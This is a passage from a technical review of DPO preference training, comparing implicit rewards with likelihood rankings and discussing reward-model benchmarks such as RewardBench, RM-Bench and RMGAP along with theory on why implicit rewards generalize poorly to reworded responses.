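The released Pythia 2.8B ranks 46.6 percent of the sampled Anthropic training pairs correctly by total log-probability. Chen and colleagues found that fine-tuning models on the chosen responses doesn't raise such scores significantly, and they explain that this kind of fine-tuning gives the model no information about how the chosen and rejected responses compare. If the DPO run started near that level, about 53 percent of all pairs began in the wrong order, and at least 48 percent of all pairs began and remained in the wrong order at the best checkpoint. The average reward margin on those remaining pairs had grown, but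 an average doesn't show how many of the margins were positive. If 70 percent of them were, then as a rough estimate the two rankings would disagree on about a third of the training set, not counting any pairs on which the likelihood was right and the reward wrong.

Chen and colleagues also looked at examples and found that the pairs that resisted flipping were substantially longer than the easy pairs. In the easy pairs, the chosen response was generally unambiguously better.

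The researchers acknowledge that the experiment covers only one dataset. Its main results concern pairs that the model trained on. Held-out pairs would presumably flip even less often, because the loss doesn't act on them directly.

### Counts of both rankings on the same pairs

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) counted these disagreements directly in *SimPO*, which introduces a training method whose reward is the policy's own log-probability per token. To motivate the method, they trained a model with ordinary DPO on UltraFeedback and checked which response in each training pair had the higher implicit reward and which had the higher log-probability per token. Among the pairs where the implicit reward favoured the chosen response, the log-probability per token favoured the rejected one almost half the time.

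Elsewhere in the paper, Meng and colleagues state the result more loosely, as a condition that only about 50 percent of the training examples satisfy. In the cross-tabulation, that figure is a share of the pairs that the reward ranks correctly, not of all pairs. If reward accuracy on the training set were 80 percent, just under 40 percent of all pairs would have a correct reward ranking but a wrong per-token ranking. Total disagreement would be higher, since it also includes any pairs with a wrong reward ranking and a correct per-token ranking.

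"Almost half" is close to what we would expect if the two rankings were unrelated and the per-token ranking were right about half the time regardless of the reward. This fits the rarity of flips. When few pairs change order, the final likelihood ranking mostly matches that of the reference model, whose per-token accuracy is around 50 percent on many datasets. The reward reflects what training added, so it can rank a pair correctly whether or not the reference model did.

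Meng and colleagues count by log-probability per token, so their figure doesn't measure the zone of disagreement defined earlier, which concerns total log-probability. In the rice pair, the warning has the higher reward and the higher log-probability per token, so the pair would count as agreement in their table, although the other answer has the higher total. A pair can also count as disagreement in their table when the reward and the total agree. Suppose the reference model gives a 26-token chosen response and a 40-token rejected one the same log-probability of −50, and training raises the chosen response to −48. The chosen response then has the higher reward and the higher total, but its log-probability per token is lower, at −1.85 compared with −1.25, only because it is shorter.

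FriendliAI's *qwen3 4b dpo ultrafeedback lora*, an undated model card, reports both scores for a version of Qwen3-4B trained with DPO on 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs at $\beta=0.1$. The developer first scored the checkpoint by the policy's own log-probability, got 49.8 percent accuracy and suspected that training had failed. Scoring the same checkpoint by implicit reward gave 66.6 percent. By the inequality above, the two rankings disagree on at least 16.8 percent of the evaluation pairs. The developer calls the first score a measurement bug, whereas Chen and colleagues think the likelihood ranking matters more in practice. The developer also tested whether length explained the low score and concluded that it didn't. One short run with a single seed is weak evidence for any particular rate, but it shows that the mismatch can still appear in a newer model.

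There appears to be no comparable survey of models from 2025 or 2026, so the larger counts describe models from 2024 and earlier. Current rates could differ, particularly where the policy writes its own training pairs and the two responses are more alike in style and length. But Yuan and colleagues found that negative reference margins, the precondition for disagreement, remain common even with a preference-trained reference model.

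### The effect of length

On the Reddit test data, every model in Chen and colleagues' detailed results scored between 23 and 25 percent when responses were ranked by total log-probability. Guessing between two responses would score about 50 percent, so something must systematically push the likelihoods towards the rejected response.

Length is the obvious possible cause of the disagreement, since chosen responses are usually longer. At an average log-probability of −1.5 per token, 20 extra tokens lower a chosen response's total log-probability by 30.

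Dividing by length raises the Reddit scores to between 41 and 45 percent and the AlpacaFarm scores to about 50 to 56 percent. But in the models that Meng and colleagues tested, it also replaces a bias toward short responses with one toward long responses, perhaps because later tokens are easier to predict from what came before. On held-out data, they found a rank correlation between response length and log-probability per token of 0.59 for a DPO model. The correlation was 0.34 for their own method, close to that of the supervised model.

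For the two DPO models in Chen and colleagues' study, switching from totals to per-token averages raises ranking accuracy by 4 to 24 points on the pairwise datasets. DPO training changed accuracy by at most 1.4 points on either measure. A ranking accuracy therefore means little unless we know which measure was used.

### Is ranking accuracy worth measuring?

Chen and colleagues study ranking accuracy because users receive samples from the policy, but they don't propose it as a measure of quality. They point out that a model could classify preference pairs very well and still write poor text. Their results support this caution, since GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and Llama-2-7B-Chat both rank 40.2 percent of AlpacaFarm pairs correctly by total log-probability.

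Another reason they give for studying it, that DPO directly optimizes it, is less convincing. They quote the original DPO paper as saying that the method "increases the relative log probability of preferred to dispreferred" responses. An increase in that quantity is a positive reward margin, but the preferred response can still be less likely than the dispreferred one.

Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, make the distinction precise. They define *contextual preference accuracy*, which is reward accuracy over the whole population of pairs and raters, with half credit for ties. Writing $P$ for this accuracy, $\mathcal{L}$ for the expected DPO loss, and $P^*$ and $\mathcal{L}^*$ for the best values that any predictor could reach, they show that

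$$P^*-P\;\le\;\sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{\mathcal{L}-\mathcal{L}^*}$$

If the expected loss is within 0.005 of the minimum, reward accuracy is within 10 points of the best possible. Wills and colleagues say this inequality follows from standard results on logistic loss. No such guarantee holds for ranking accuracy, which also depends on the reference margin. On this view, a DPO model with low ranking accuracy hasn't necessarily failed at the task its loss defines, though it may still have failed at what its developer wanted. Wills and colleagues add that high contextual preference accuracy doesn't establish that the policy writes better responses.

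Their definition also shows why neither measure should be expected to reach 100 percent when each label is a single person's vote. If 70 percent of raters would prefer one response in each pair, a predictor that always picks the majority's choice matches only 70 percent of the votes.

Meng and colleagues favour the per-token average because, they argue, it approximates the quantity that guides generation. That is true of some forms of beam search, which keeps several partial responses at once and can rank them by average log-probability. But chat models don't usually generate text this way, and Meng and colleagues didn't use beam search for their two main benchmarks. For AlpacaEval 2, they sampled one token at a time at temperatures between 0.5 and 0.9, which make likely tokens even more likely. For Arena-Hard, they took the most probable token at each step. Neither procedure uses an average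 over the response, so Chen and colleagues' objection to length-normalized rankings still holds.

Total log-probability measures only how likely the policy is to sample the exact strings in the pair. Most of the responses in these datasets came from other models or from people, and a typical one is so improbable under the policy that in practice the policy will never generate it. The likelihood ranking is therefore informative only to the extent that the two strings represent broader kinds of answer.

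Even then, the totals can mislead. The policy in the rice example is about 55 times as likely to write answer B, the all-clear, as answer A, the warning. Suppose every wording of the all-clear is as probable as B, every wording of the warning is as probable as A, and there are 110 times as many wordings of the warning. The policy would then give the warning twice as often as the all-clear, even though it ranks the pair wrongly by likelihood. Longer answers generally have more possible wordings, with the probability spread more thinly over them. A policy can therefore have low ranking accuracy on pairs with long chosen responses and still usually give the preferred kind of answer.

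In *AMaPO*, Deng, Feng and Lei (2025) equate ranking accuracy with the ability to classify preferences correctly, which they call the "paramount determinant" of whether DPO-style methods succeed. They use ranking accuracy as their main metric because win rates are expensive and awkward to track during training. They cite Chen and colleagues for its predictive value, but note that this holds only within a certain distance from the reference model.

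Deng and colleagues also treat quantities that can differ as if they were the same. They describe ranking accuracy as a property of the implicit reward model but define it by the policy's total likelihoods. For the analysis, they replace the totals with a transformed score and state that its sign matches the original ranking whenever the transformations are linear or monotonic. Length normalization divides each response's log-probability by that response's length, so the two transformations have different slopes and the signs needn't match. The rice pair is a counterexample, with a margin of −4 by total and +0.6 per token. An improvement on the transformed score could therefore leave the likelihood ranking unchanged.

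The objections about length and wording don't apply when each answer is a single token, as when the model answers a multiple-choice question with one letter. The difference in log-probability then gives the exact odds of sampling one answer over the other at a temperature of 1. If the reward and the likelihood rank two letters in opposite orders, the model will more often write the letter with the higher likelihood.

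## Testing DPO checkpoints as reward models

A reward-model benchmark checks a reward against a set of labeled preference pairs. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) introduced RewardBench, which became the most widely used one, in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*. They tested many released DPO models alongside explicit reward models, then scored some of the DPO models again using only the policy's likelihoods.

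A DPO *checkpoint* is a saved copy of the policy. To score a response, the evaluator runs the policy over the prompt and response and adds up the log-probabilities of the response's tokens. The evaluator then does the same with the reference model and subtracts that total from the policy's to get the log-ratio. Each model processes the existing text in one forward pass and generates nothing, so comparing a pair of responses takes four passes. The evaluator can leave out $\beta$ and $Z(x)$, which don't affect the comparison. On the rice question the two log-ratios are +4 and −2, so the pair counts as correct.

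An explicit reward model scores each response in one pass, without a second model. To score responses with a DPO checkpoint, the evaluator must also know which reference model the developer used, and this matters a great deal.

### RewardBench and its results

RewardBench has five sections. Random guessing scores 50 percent on each.

| Section | Pairs | Chosen response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|---|
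| Chat | 358 | From a stronger model, or highly rated | From a weaker model, or poorly rated |
| Chat Hard | 456 | Follows the instruction | Often a fluent answer to a slightly different instruction |
| Safety | 740 | Refuses a harmful request, or answers a harmless one that sounds harmful | Does the opposite |
| Reasoning | 1,431 | Working code or a correct maths solution | Code with a bug or a wrong solution |
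| Prior Sets | About 17,200 | Preferred in older preference test sets | Not preferred |

The overall score is a weighted average of the section scores. Prior Sets has half the weight of each other section because Lambert and colleagues considered it noisy and its tasks poorly defined.

These results, from 2024, compare an explicit reward model with three DPO models.

| Section | ArmoRM-Llama3-8B (explicit) | Tulu-2-DPO-70B | Zephyr-7B-beta | Qwen1.5-14B-Chat |
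|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 89.0 | 76.1 | 71.8 | 69.8 |
| Chat | 96.9 | 97.5 | 95.3 | 57.3 |
| Chat Hard | 76.8 | 60.5 | 62.7 | 70.2 |
| Safety | 92.2 | 83.9 | 61.0 | 76.3 |
| Reasoning | 97.3 | 74.1 | 77.9 | 89.6 |
| Prior Sets | 74.3 | 52.8 | 52.2 | 41.2 |

ArmoRM was the best open model on the benchmark, and Tulu-2-DPO-70B was among the strongest DPO models. The 13-point gap between them doesn't isolate the effect of DPO, because ArmoRM builds on Llama 3, Tulu 2 builds on the older Llama 2, and their training data differ. The overall score rose with size in the Tulu family, from 71.7 at 7 billion parameters to 76.1 at 70 billion, but not among the Qwen1.5 models, which scored 68.7 at 7 billion and 68.2 at 72 billion.

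The most striking gap between explicit reward models and DPO models is on Prior Sets, which include Anthropic's helpfulness data, Reddit votes and human comparisons of summaries. Good explicit reward models scored about 74 percent, while DPO models mostly stayed near 50. This may be partly because some explicit models had trained on the training splits of these datasets. But the Starling reward models had not, and Starling-RM-34B still scored 71.4 percent. Lambert and colleagues put the highest achievable score on two of the older datasets at 60 to 70 percent, because raters disagree with one another.

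Human labels don't seem to be the obstacle in themselves. Lambert and colleagues also tested models on human judgements of answers to MT-Bench, a set of chat questions, but left the results out of the overall score because they feared that models had seen the data. Tulu-2-DPO-70B agreed with 63.9 percent of those judgements and ArmoRM with 67.8 percent, a gap of about 4 points, compared with 21 on Prior Sets. A DPO model's implicit reward can therefore track human preferences on some kinds of text and be close to useless on others.

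The Reddit results help show whether the implicit reward and the likelihood get the same pairs wrong, which ranking accuracy alone couldn't settle. Chen and colleagues' models ranked only 23 to 25 percent of Reddit pairs correctly by total log-probability. For Tulu-2-DPO-7B, one of the models in both studies, the implicit reward ranked 45.6 percent of RewardBench's Reddit pairs correctly, which is still below chance but about 20 points above the likelihood ranking. If the two samples are comparable, the rankings disagree on at least a fifth of the pairs. RewardBench uses a filtered version of the data with clearer vote margins, so the true figure could differ somewhat.

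### The same checkpoints without their reference models

Lambert and colleagues tested 14 DPO models as reward models, with and without the reference model. The score with the reference model is the implicit reward, while the score without it depends only on the probability the policy assigns to each response. The last four columns give the change, in percentage points, from removing the reference model.

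| Model | Average with reference | Average without | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct | 82.2 | 64.2 | −6.4 | −28.5 | −35.3 | −1.6 |
| Tulu-2-DPO-13B | 78.8 | 62.9 | −10.3 | −19.0 | −36.5 | +2.2 |
| Nous-Hermes-2-Mistral-7B-DPO | 78.0 | 62.5 | −6.1 | −21.2 | −48.7 | +13.7 |
| Zephyr-7B-beta | 75.4 | 64.5 | −9.2 | −16.6 | −18.3 | +0.5 |
| Qwen1.5-72B-Chat | 72.2 | 64.1 | +25.1 | −30.7 | −26.8 | −0.2 |
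| Qwen1.5-7B-Chat | 71.3 | 66.8 | +35.8 | −29.9 | −27.9 | +3.9 |
| Zephyr-7B-Gemma | 70.4 | 62.4 | −11.5 | −15.9 | −9.8 | +5.4 |
| Range over all 14 | 69.7 to 82.2 | 59.6 to 66.8 | −16.2 to +35.8 | −30.7 to −9.7 | −48.7 to −9.8 | −1.6 to +13.7 |

Using likelihood instead of implicit reward lowered every model's average by between 4.5 and 18 points and narrowed the gap between the best and worst models from 12.5 points to 7.2. We would expect a smaller gap if the likelihood ranking mostly reflects what language models have in common, such as a preference for ordinary, fluent text.

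A model's implicit reward and its likelihood can differ in accuracy on the same pairs only if they rank some of those pairs differently, so the gap between the two accuracies is the minimum share of pairs on which they disagree. For the Nous-Hermes model, this minimum is close to half of the Safety pairs. On Chat Hard, it ranges from about 10 to 31 percent across the 14 models.

Accuracy on Reasoning changes little between the two scores, though they could still rank many pairs differently. Zephyr-7B-beta's accuracy was about 78 percent by either score, which is compatible with disagreement on anywhere from almost none of the pairs to 44 percent of them. But there is good reason to expect more agreement on Reasoning, because the two programs in many of the code pairs differ by only one or two tokens. They have nearly the same length and style, and a model that has read a lot of code is likely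 to give the working version a higher probability even before preference training. When it does, the reference margin is positive, so a correct reward ranking implies a correct likelihood ranking.

For some pairs in Chat Hard and Safety, the reference model plausibly favors the rejected response by a large margin. In Chat Hard, that response may be polished text that answers the wrong question. In Safety, it may be a direct answer to a harmful request, which a model without much safety training could assign a higher probability than a refusal. DPO may reduce the margin without reversing it, in which case the implicit reward favors the chosen response while the policy still gives the rejected one a higher probability.

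Length complicates this reading. Summed log-probabilities penalize longer responses, and Lambert and colleagues do not make clear whether they corrected for this in the comparison. They tried to build RewardBench so that chosen responses were no longer than rejected ones, which would make the penalty harmless or even helpful. The clearest exception is a group of 250 Safety pairs in which the chosen response fully answers a harmless question and the rejected one is a refusal, sometimes a single stock sentence.

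That group makes up only about 34 percent of the Safety pairs, so it can't explain the whole fall. Even if the Nous-Hermes model's likelihoods ranked all of those pairs wrongly, about 15 points of its 48.7-point fall would have to come from harmful requests. In the pairs behind those 15 points, the implicit reward favoured the refusal while the policy gave the harmful answer a higher likelihood score. The policy might still refuse if a user made the request, but in different words from the refusal in the pair.

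The scores in the table are less certain than the changes in them. Mixtral's average with the reference model is 82.2, but the mean of its four section scores on the main leaderboard is 77.8. For other models, the two averages differ by smaller amounts, in both directions. Lambert and colleagues may have used different versions of the data or the scoring code for the two tables.

### Missing and mistaken reference models

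On Chat, the three Qwen models in this comparison scored between 53.6 and 62.3 percent by implicit reward on the main leaderboard, while the other 11 models all scored above 86. Adding the changes from the comparison to those scores puts the Qwen models at roughly 87 to 89 percent by likelihood, similar to the others. So their low scores seem to come from the log-ratio rather than from the policies.

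A wrong reference model could cause this. Lambert and colleagues note that the documentation for the Qwen chat models and Mixtral says that the developers used DPO but not which model they started from. Suppose the developers started DPO from a fine-tuned model and the evaluators used the pretrained one as the reference. The log-ratio would then combine two changes:

$$\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{pretrained}}}=\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{fine-tuned}}}+\log\frac{\pi_{\text{fine-tuned}}}{\pi_{\text{pretrained}}}$$

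Only the first term on the right reflects preference training, and the second could easily favour the rejected response. But this explanation is uncertain, because Mixtral's reference model is also undocumented, yet Mixtral scored 95 percent on Chat.

Lambert and colleagues also tested a wrong reference model deliberately. They replaced the correct one with a similar but different base model, and accuracy fell to about the level of random guessing. They mention the result in a single sentence without giving scores, but the algebra shows how it can happen. If $\Delta_{\text{ref}}'$ is the substitute's margin on a pair, the score difference becomes

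$$\Delta_\pi-\Delta_{\text{ref}}'=\frac{m}{\beta}+\big(\Delta_{\text{ref}}-\Delta_{\text{ref}}'\big)$$

The first term is the gain from training, and the second is the difference between the two reference models. If training raises a pair's margin by 5, but the substitute's margin is 15 higher than the correct reference's, the result is −10 and the evaluator records an error. When these differences are usually larger than the gains, the benchmark mostly measures how the two reference models differ.

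A wrong reference model was apparently worse than none, since the likelihoods alone still averaged 60 to 67 percent. Subtracting a similar model's log-probabilities may remove much of the signal both models share about good answers, such as their tendency to assign working code a higher probability than broken code. The remainder is the small effect of preference training, mixed with unrelated differences between the models.

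### RM-Bench

Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) reached a more favourable conclusion about DPO models in *RM-Bench*. They argued that older benchmarks often take the chosen response from a strong model and the rejected one from a weak model, so a reward model can succeed by recognizing the strong model's style. In most of RM-Bench, GPT-4o writes both responses, and the rejected one contains an error. In one pair, the responses explain Schrödinger's cat in nearly identical sentences, but the rejected one attributes the paradox to quantum entanglement instead of superposition. For harmful requests, an uncensored model writes the rejected answers.

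Each response comes in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting. Comparing every chosen version with every rejected version gives nine comparisons per prompt. A comparison is "easy" if the chosen response has the more elaborate style and "hard" if the rejected response does.

To test the two kinds of reward fairly, Liu and colleagues used models from the Tulu 2.5 series. For each of four preference datasets, they compared an explicit reward model with a DPO model trained on the same data. They scored the DPO model both with and without its reference model, Tulu-2-13B.

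| Training data | Explicit reward model | DPO with reference | DPO without reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic helpfulness and harmlessness | 60.1 | 62.1 | 54.4 |
| Stack Exchange | 56.9 | 59.9 | 53.6 |
| Nectar | 54.1 | 58.8 | 44.6 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | 52.2 | 57.5 | 47.8 |

The DPO model scored higher than the explicit reward model on all four datasets, by between 2.0 and 5.3 points. Removing the reference model lowered its scores by between 6.3 and 14.2 points, leaving it below the explicit model on every dataset. The comparison covers one family of models, and all the scores are only modestly above the 50 percent that guessing would achieve. But unlike the RewardBench leaderboard, it controls for the training data.

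Liu and colleagues suggest that DPO's advantage comes from the reference model, citing the drop in performance without it. The drop shows that the log-ratio is a better score than the likelihood, but it doesn't explain why the log-ratio did better than an explicit reward model, which has no reference model.

DPO models do less well in the wider results. Only two of the top 20 models on RM-Bench are DPO models, SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct at 64.8 percent and Tulu-2-DPO-13B at 63.8. The best explicit reward model scored 70.1. The two DPO models also have almost opposite weaknesses. Tulu falls from 86.9 percent on the easy comparisons to 37.7 on the hard ones, so it often scores a detailed wrong answer above a short correct one. SOLAR rises from 57.5 to 69.4, which is consistent with a bias towards short, plain answers. Scoring by implicit reward therefore doesn't produce a single style bias.

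When a DPO model's reference model is unavailable, RM-Bench sets the reference probability to 1 for every response. Because log 1 is zero, the "implicit reward" is then just the policy's log-probability. *Reward Auditor* (2025), which tests reward models under realistic perturbations, uses the same rule. A DPO model's score can therefore come from either ranking, with or without the reference model, and readers need to check which one the evaluators used. In the matched comparison, this choice changed the score by up to 14 points.

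### Later benchmarks

DPO checkpoints have become less prominent in newer benchmarks. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested more than 100 reward models on 1,865 prompts. Most prompts have one correct response and three wrong ones, which lowers the chance level to 25 percent. Models score about 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench. The published list of top models contains only trained reward models and general chat models prompted as judges. An explicit reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B leads the list with 84.1 percent.

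The RewardBench 2 experiments use DPO checkpoints as starting points for explicit reward models. Malik and colleagues took Tulu 3 8B at different stages of its training, added a scoring layer and trained the result on preference pairs. With their largest data mixture, the best reward model scored 68.2 percent when started from the supervised version and 68.7 percent when started from the DPO version. With the Tulu preference data alone, the scores were 63.5 and 62.0 percent, respectively. Whatever the policy had learned about preferences from DPO gave the explicit reward model no clear advantage.

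*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) is a benchmark that scores DPO checkpoints directly. It tests whether reward models adapt to what a particular user wants. For each of 1,097 tasks, language models wrote four responses in different styles and a separate prompt suited to each one. For a question about armed robbery, one prompt asks for a precise legal definition and another for an explanation suitable for teenagers at a safety workshop. A response that is right for one prompt can therefore be wrong for another.

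| Model | Pairs ranked correctly | Best of four chosen correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50% | 25% |
| Zephyr-7B-beta (DPO) | 54.5% | 29.9% |
| Tulu-3-8B-DPO | 55.4% | 31.1% |
| Tulu-3-8B-RM (explicit) | 62.7% | 39.3% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B (explicit) | 70.0% | 49.2% |

The two Tulu models share a base model, but the explicit reward model scores 7 to 8 points higher on RMGAP, reversing the matched result on RM-Bench. This may be partly because RM-Bench pairs mostly contain an error, while RMGAP responses are all acceptable answers to some version of the question. Differences in how implicit and explicit rewards generalize may also contribute. Razin and colleagues trace these differences partly to the implicit reward's reliance on exact tokens.

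The two DPO models were often wrong, but erratic scoring doesn't seem to be the reason. When Zhou and Li reworded the prompts, these models ranked all four responses in exactly the same order 56 and 59 percent of the time, about as often as the most consistent explicit models.

Zephyr-7B-beta dates from 2023 and Tulu 3 from 2024, so even the recent benchmark gives little information about models trained with current methods, such as online DPO. Explicit reward models lead the public rankings, but the two matched comparisons gave conflicting results, so it isn't clear that an implicit reward is always the weaker grader.

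### What a benchmark score measures

These benchmarks measure how often a reward agrees with labels on existing responses, which is useful for someone who wants to grade text with the checkpoint. For example, Malik and colleagues had one model write 16 answers to each question and used each of 113 reward models to select the best. The reward models' benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the selected answers.

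The scores predicted the results of reinforcement learning less well. Malik and colleagues trained policies with 17 reward models. Those scoring between 49.8 and 68.5 on the benchmark produced similarly good policies, as long as the reward model and the policy had a common origin and similar training prompts. Some higher-scoring reward models from a different origin produced worse policies. Liu and colleagues trained policies with explicit reward models and found that the policies' results on maths, code and safety tasks had a correlation of 0.55 with RM-Bench scores and 0.21 with RewardBench scores. With only four reward models, neither correlation was statistically significant.

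Both experiments tested how well a reward model selects another model's outputs or trains another model, not whether a DPO checkpoint's own outputs follow its implicit reward. The RewardBench score can't show this either, because it doesn't depend on the size of the reward margin. If training raised the log-probability of every chosen response by 0.01 relative to the rejected one, the checkpoint would score 100 percent, although its odds of writing the chosen response over the rejected one would have changed by only about 1 percent. A checkpoint identical to its reference model would score zero, because every pair would be a tie, even if it wrote excellent answers.

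This matters most for the Safety section, which Lambert and colleagues suggest as a quick check on a model's behaviour, especially for models trained with DPO. The Nous-Hermes model scored 82.3 percent there by implicit reward, which means training usually shifted probability towards the safer response in each pair. But the trained model still gave the harmful response a higher likelihood in many pairs.

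## Why implicit rewards fail on reworded and unfamiliar responses

The matched comparisons on RM-Bench and RMGAP gave conflicting results, and neither varied how far the test responses were from the training data. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) varied this in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*. They trained an explicit reward model and a DPO policy from the same language model on the same preference pairs, then compared how accurately the two rewards ranked pairs from other sources.

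The experiments used three language models and three training datasets: Chatbot Arena conversations, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, and UltraFeedback. The familiar test pairs came from the training dataset but were not used in training. The unfamiliar ones came from five other datasets. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over three training runs.

| Model | Training data | Familiar, implicit | Familiar, explicit | Unfamiliar, implicit | Unfamiliar, explicit |
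|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | Arena | 74.6 | 75.3 | 59.2 | 62.2 |
| Gemma 2B | Anthropic | 70.8 | 70.8 | 59.7 | 64.1 |
| Gemma 2B | UltraFeedback | 74.8 | 77.5 | 62.0 | 65.6 |
| Gemma 7B | Arena | 81.2 | 79.1 | 64.3 | 65.3 |
| Gemma 7B | Anthropic | 75.3 | 71.7 | 66.3 | 68.3 |
| Gemma 7B | UltraFeedback | 79.9 | 82.5 | 67.7 | 69.0 |
| Mistral 7B | Arena | 81.1 | 78.8 | 62.6 | 64.6 |
| Mistral 7B | Anthropic | 70.7 | 72.3 | 63.2 | 68.1 |
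| Mistral 7B | UltraFeedback | 81.7 | 81.6 | 66.4 | 69.2 |

The implicit and explicit rewards were equally accurate on average on familiar pairs, but the explicit model was more accurate in all nine rows on unfamiliar pairs. Lin and colleagues report that, across all their tests with unfamiliar data, the implicit reward lost 3 percent accuracy on average and 7 percent at most.

Despite these averages, the implicit reward was the more accurate one for Gemma 2B in 4 of the 15 combinations of training data and unfamiliar test data, though in one of them by less than a tenth of a point. The test data is also only approximately "unfamiliar", since one test dataset, Nectar, takes some of its prompts from UltraFeedback and from Anthropic's data.

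To separate the possible causes, Lin and colleagues changed only the prompts or only the responses. In one test, Gemma 2B learned from summaries of Reddit posts and then ranked summaries of news articles. In another, the prompts still came from UltraFeedback, but versions of Llama 3 8B wrote new responses and GPT-4 labelled them. In both tests, the implicit reward did worse than the explicit one.

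The implicit reward also produced a weaker policy than the explicit one. Lin and colleagues had Gemma 2B write eight responses to each prompt, used one of the two rewards to pick the best and worst, and ran DPO on the resulting pairs. After two rounds, the model's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval had risen from 10.1 percent to 13.9 percent with the explicit reward and to 11.1 percent with the implicit one.

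### How training on one response changes the reward of another

Lin and colleagues measured the gap but didn't establish its cause. Razin and colleagues looked for a cause in how a training step on one response affects the rewards of other responses.

A language model computes a *hidden representation* of the text it processes, a long list of numbers that captures much of the text's meaning. An explicit reward model multiplies the representation $h$ of the full prompt and response by a list of learned weights $u$, so the reward is $\langle u,h\rangle$. An implicit reward uses the probabilities of the response's tokens. The model computes these from the representation at each position, using an *unembedding matrix* with one row of weights for each token in the vocabulary.

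Razin and colleagues assume that training leaves the representations unchanged and adjusts only $u$ or the unembedding matrix. Consider one gradient step on a pair with chosen response $y_w$ and rejected response $y_l$. For some other response $y'$ to a prompt $x'$, the explicit reward changes by

$$\Delta r_{\text{explicit}}(x',y')=\eta\, g\,\langle h',\,h_w-h_l\rangle$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, and $g=\sigma(-m)$ is the weight the loss gives to a pair with reward margin $m$. The reward of $y'$ rises if its representation $h'$ is more closely aligned with that of the chosen response than with that of the rejected response. Wording affects the reward change only through the representations, so a paraphrase with a similar representation gets a similar increase.

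The implicit reward's change compares every position $k$ of the new response with every position $j$ of the two training responses:

$$\Delta r_{\text{implicit}}(x',y')\approx\eta\, g\,\beta^2\Big[\sum_{k,j}\rho_{kj}(y_w)\,\langle h'_k,h^w_j\rangle-\sum_{k,j}\rho_{kj}(y_l)\,\langle h'_k,h^l_j\rangle\Big]$$

The representations $h'_k$, $h^w_j$ and $h^l_j$ are those from which the model predicts the token at each position. The coefficient $\rho$ depends on the tokens themselves. With $p'_k$ and $p_j$ for the model's probability distributions over the next token at the two positions, and $v$ for either training response,

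$$\rho_{kj}(v)=\mathbb{1}[y'_k=v_j]-p_j(y'_k)-p'_k(v_j)+\langle p'_k,p_j\rangle$$

The first term is 1 if the two tokens are the same and 0 otherwise. When they match, $\rho$ is positive, and similarity to the chosen response raises the new response's reward, as in an explicit model. When they differ, $\rho$ can be negative, particularly if each token would have been likely in the other's place, as synonyms often are. Similarity to the chosen response then *lowers* the reward.

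A one-word version of the rice question shows how this happens. Suppose the model answers "No" with probability 0.5, "Yes" with 0.3, and "Never" and "Sure" with 0.05 each. "No" is the chosen answer and "Yes" the rejected one. A training step raises the logit of "No" by 0.1 and lowers that of "Yes" by 0.1. The probabilities must still add up to one, so the log-probability of "No" rises by about 0.08, that of "Yes" falls by about 0.12, and those of "Never" and "Sure" each fall by about 0.02. "Never" means much the same as the preferred answer, yet it loses as much reward as "Sure", which gives the opposite advice.

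### Responses made of unseen tokens

Razin and colleagues' Theorem 2 generalizes the last part of that example. It assumes the representations stay fixed, every training response is a single token, and both kinds of reward model can rank all the training pairs correctly. With a small enough learning rate, gradient descent then brings both training losses towards zero. But on test pairs whose two tokens never appeared as training responses, the implicit reward's accuracy is exactly 0.5 throughout training. This holds for any starting weights and any representations, however well they capture meaning.

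In a one-token pair, both answers follow the same prompt, so the sum that normalizes the probabilities cancels from the reward margin. Training therefore changes only the matrix rows of tokens that occur in the training pairs. Two unseen tokens keep their original rows, so the margin between them stays at zero. The accuracy is 0.5 because ties count as half correct.

The explicit model can do better because its weights $u$ converge towards the direction that separates chosen from rejected training representations by the widest margin. It eventually ranks correctly every test pair that this direction ranks correctly, which could be all of them or very few, depending on the representations.

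The assumptions are strong, since real responses have many tokens, paraphrases share words with the originals, and ordinary training also changes the representations, which adds terms to both formulas. The result also covers only new responses, not new prompts. Razin and colleagues cite earlier work by Im and Li, who proved under similar conditions that implicit rewards can generalize to new prompts when the responses stay the same.

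### Paraphrases of yes and no

Razin and colleagues then ran a small experiment without these restrictions. They used statements from the Persona dataset, in which a model is asked whether it agrees with a description of itself, with 80 for training and 40 for testing. They paired each statement with one of four chosen responses that agree, such as "A truthful reply is yes", and one of four rejected responses that disagree, such as "My judgement: no". The paraphrases were "My response would be certainly" or "absolutely" for agreement, and "I lean toward not really" or "nope" for disagreement.

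The researchers trained four models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, this time updating all the weights. The table gives average accuracy.

| Responses | Prompts | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Training and test | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Paraphrased | Training | 1.0 | 0.022 |
| Paraphrased | Test | 1.0 | 0.019 |

The implicit reward still ranked responses correctly on new prompts, but it reversed the ranking almost every time the responses were reworded. Other learning rates and values of $\beta$ gave similar results. The explicit model's success also fits the theory. The widest-margin direction that Razin and colleagues computed from the untrained models' representations ranked all the paraphrased pairs correctly for the instruction-tuned models and about 97 percent of them for the others.

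An accuracy of 0.02 is much worse than the 0.5 that the ties in Theorem 2 would give, and the choice of phrases may be part of the reason. Two of the four rejected training responses begin with "My", and so do both agreeing paraphrases. Training that makes "My" less likely as a first word would lower the reward of those paraphrases. The failure would still come from surface wording, but other paraphrases might have produced an accuracy closer to 0.5. Razin and colleagues don't report a test with other paraphrases.

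The reward failed to measure agreement here, but it correctly measured a change in the policy, because training had made the disagreeing paraphrases more likely relative to the agreeing ones. The policy could still agree more often overall, using the wording it had learned. A reward computed on a few strings therefore describes how training changed the probability of those strings. The probability of expressing the same opinion in any wording may have moved in the opposite direction.

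### Paraphrase, translation and new subjects

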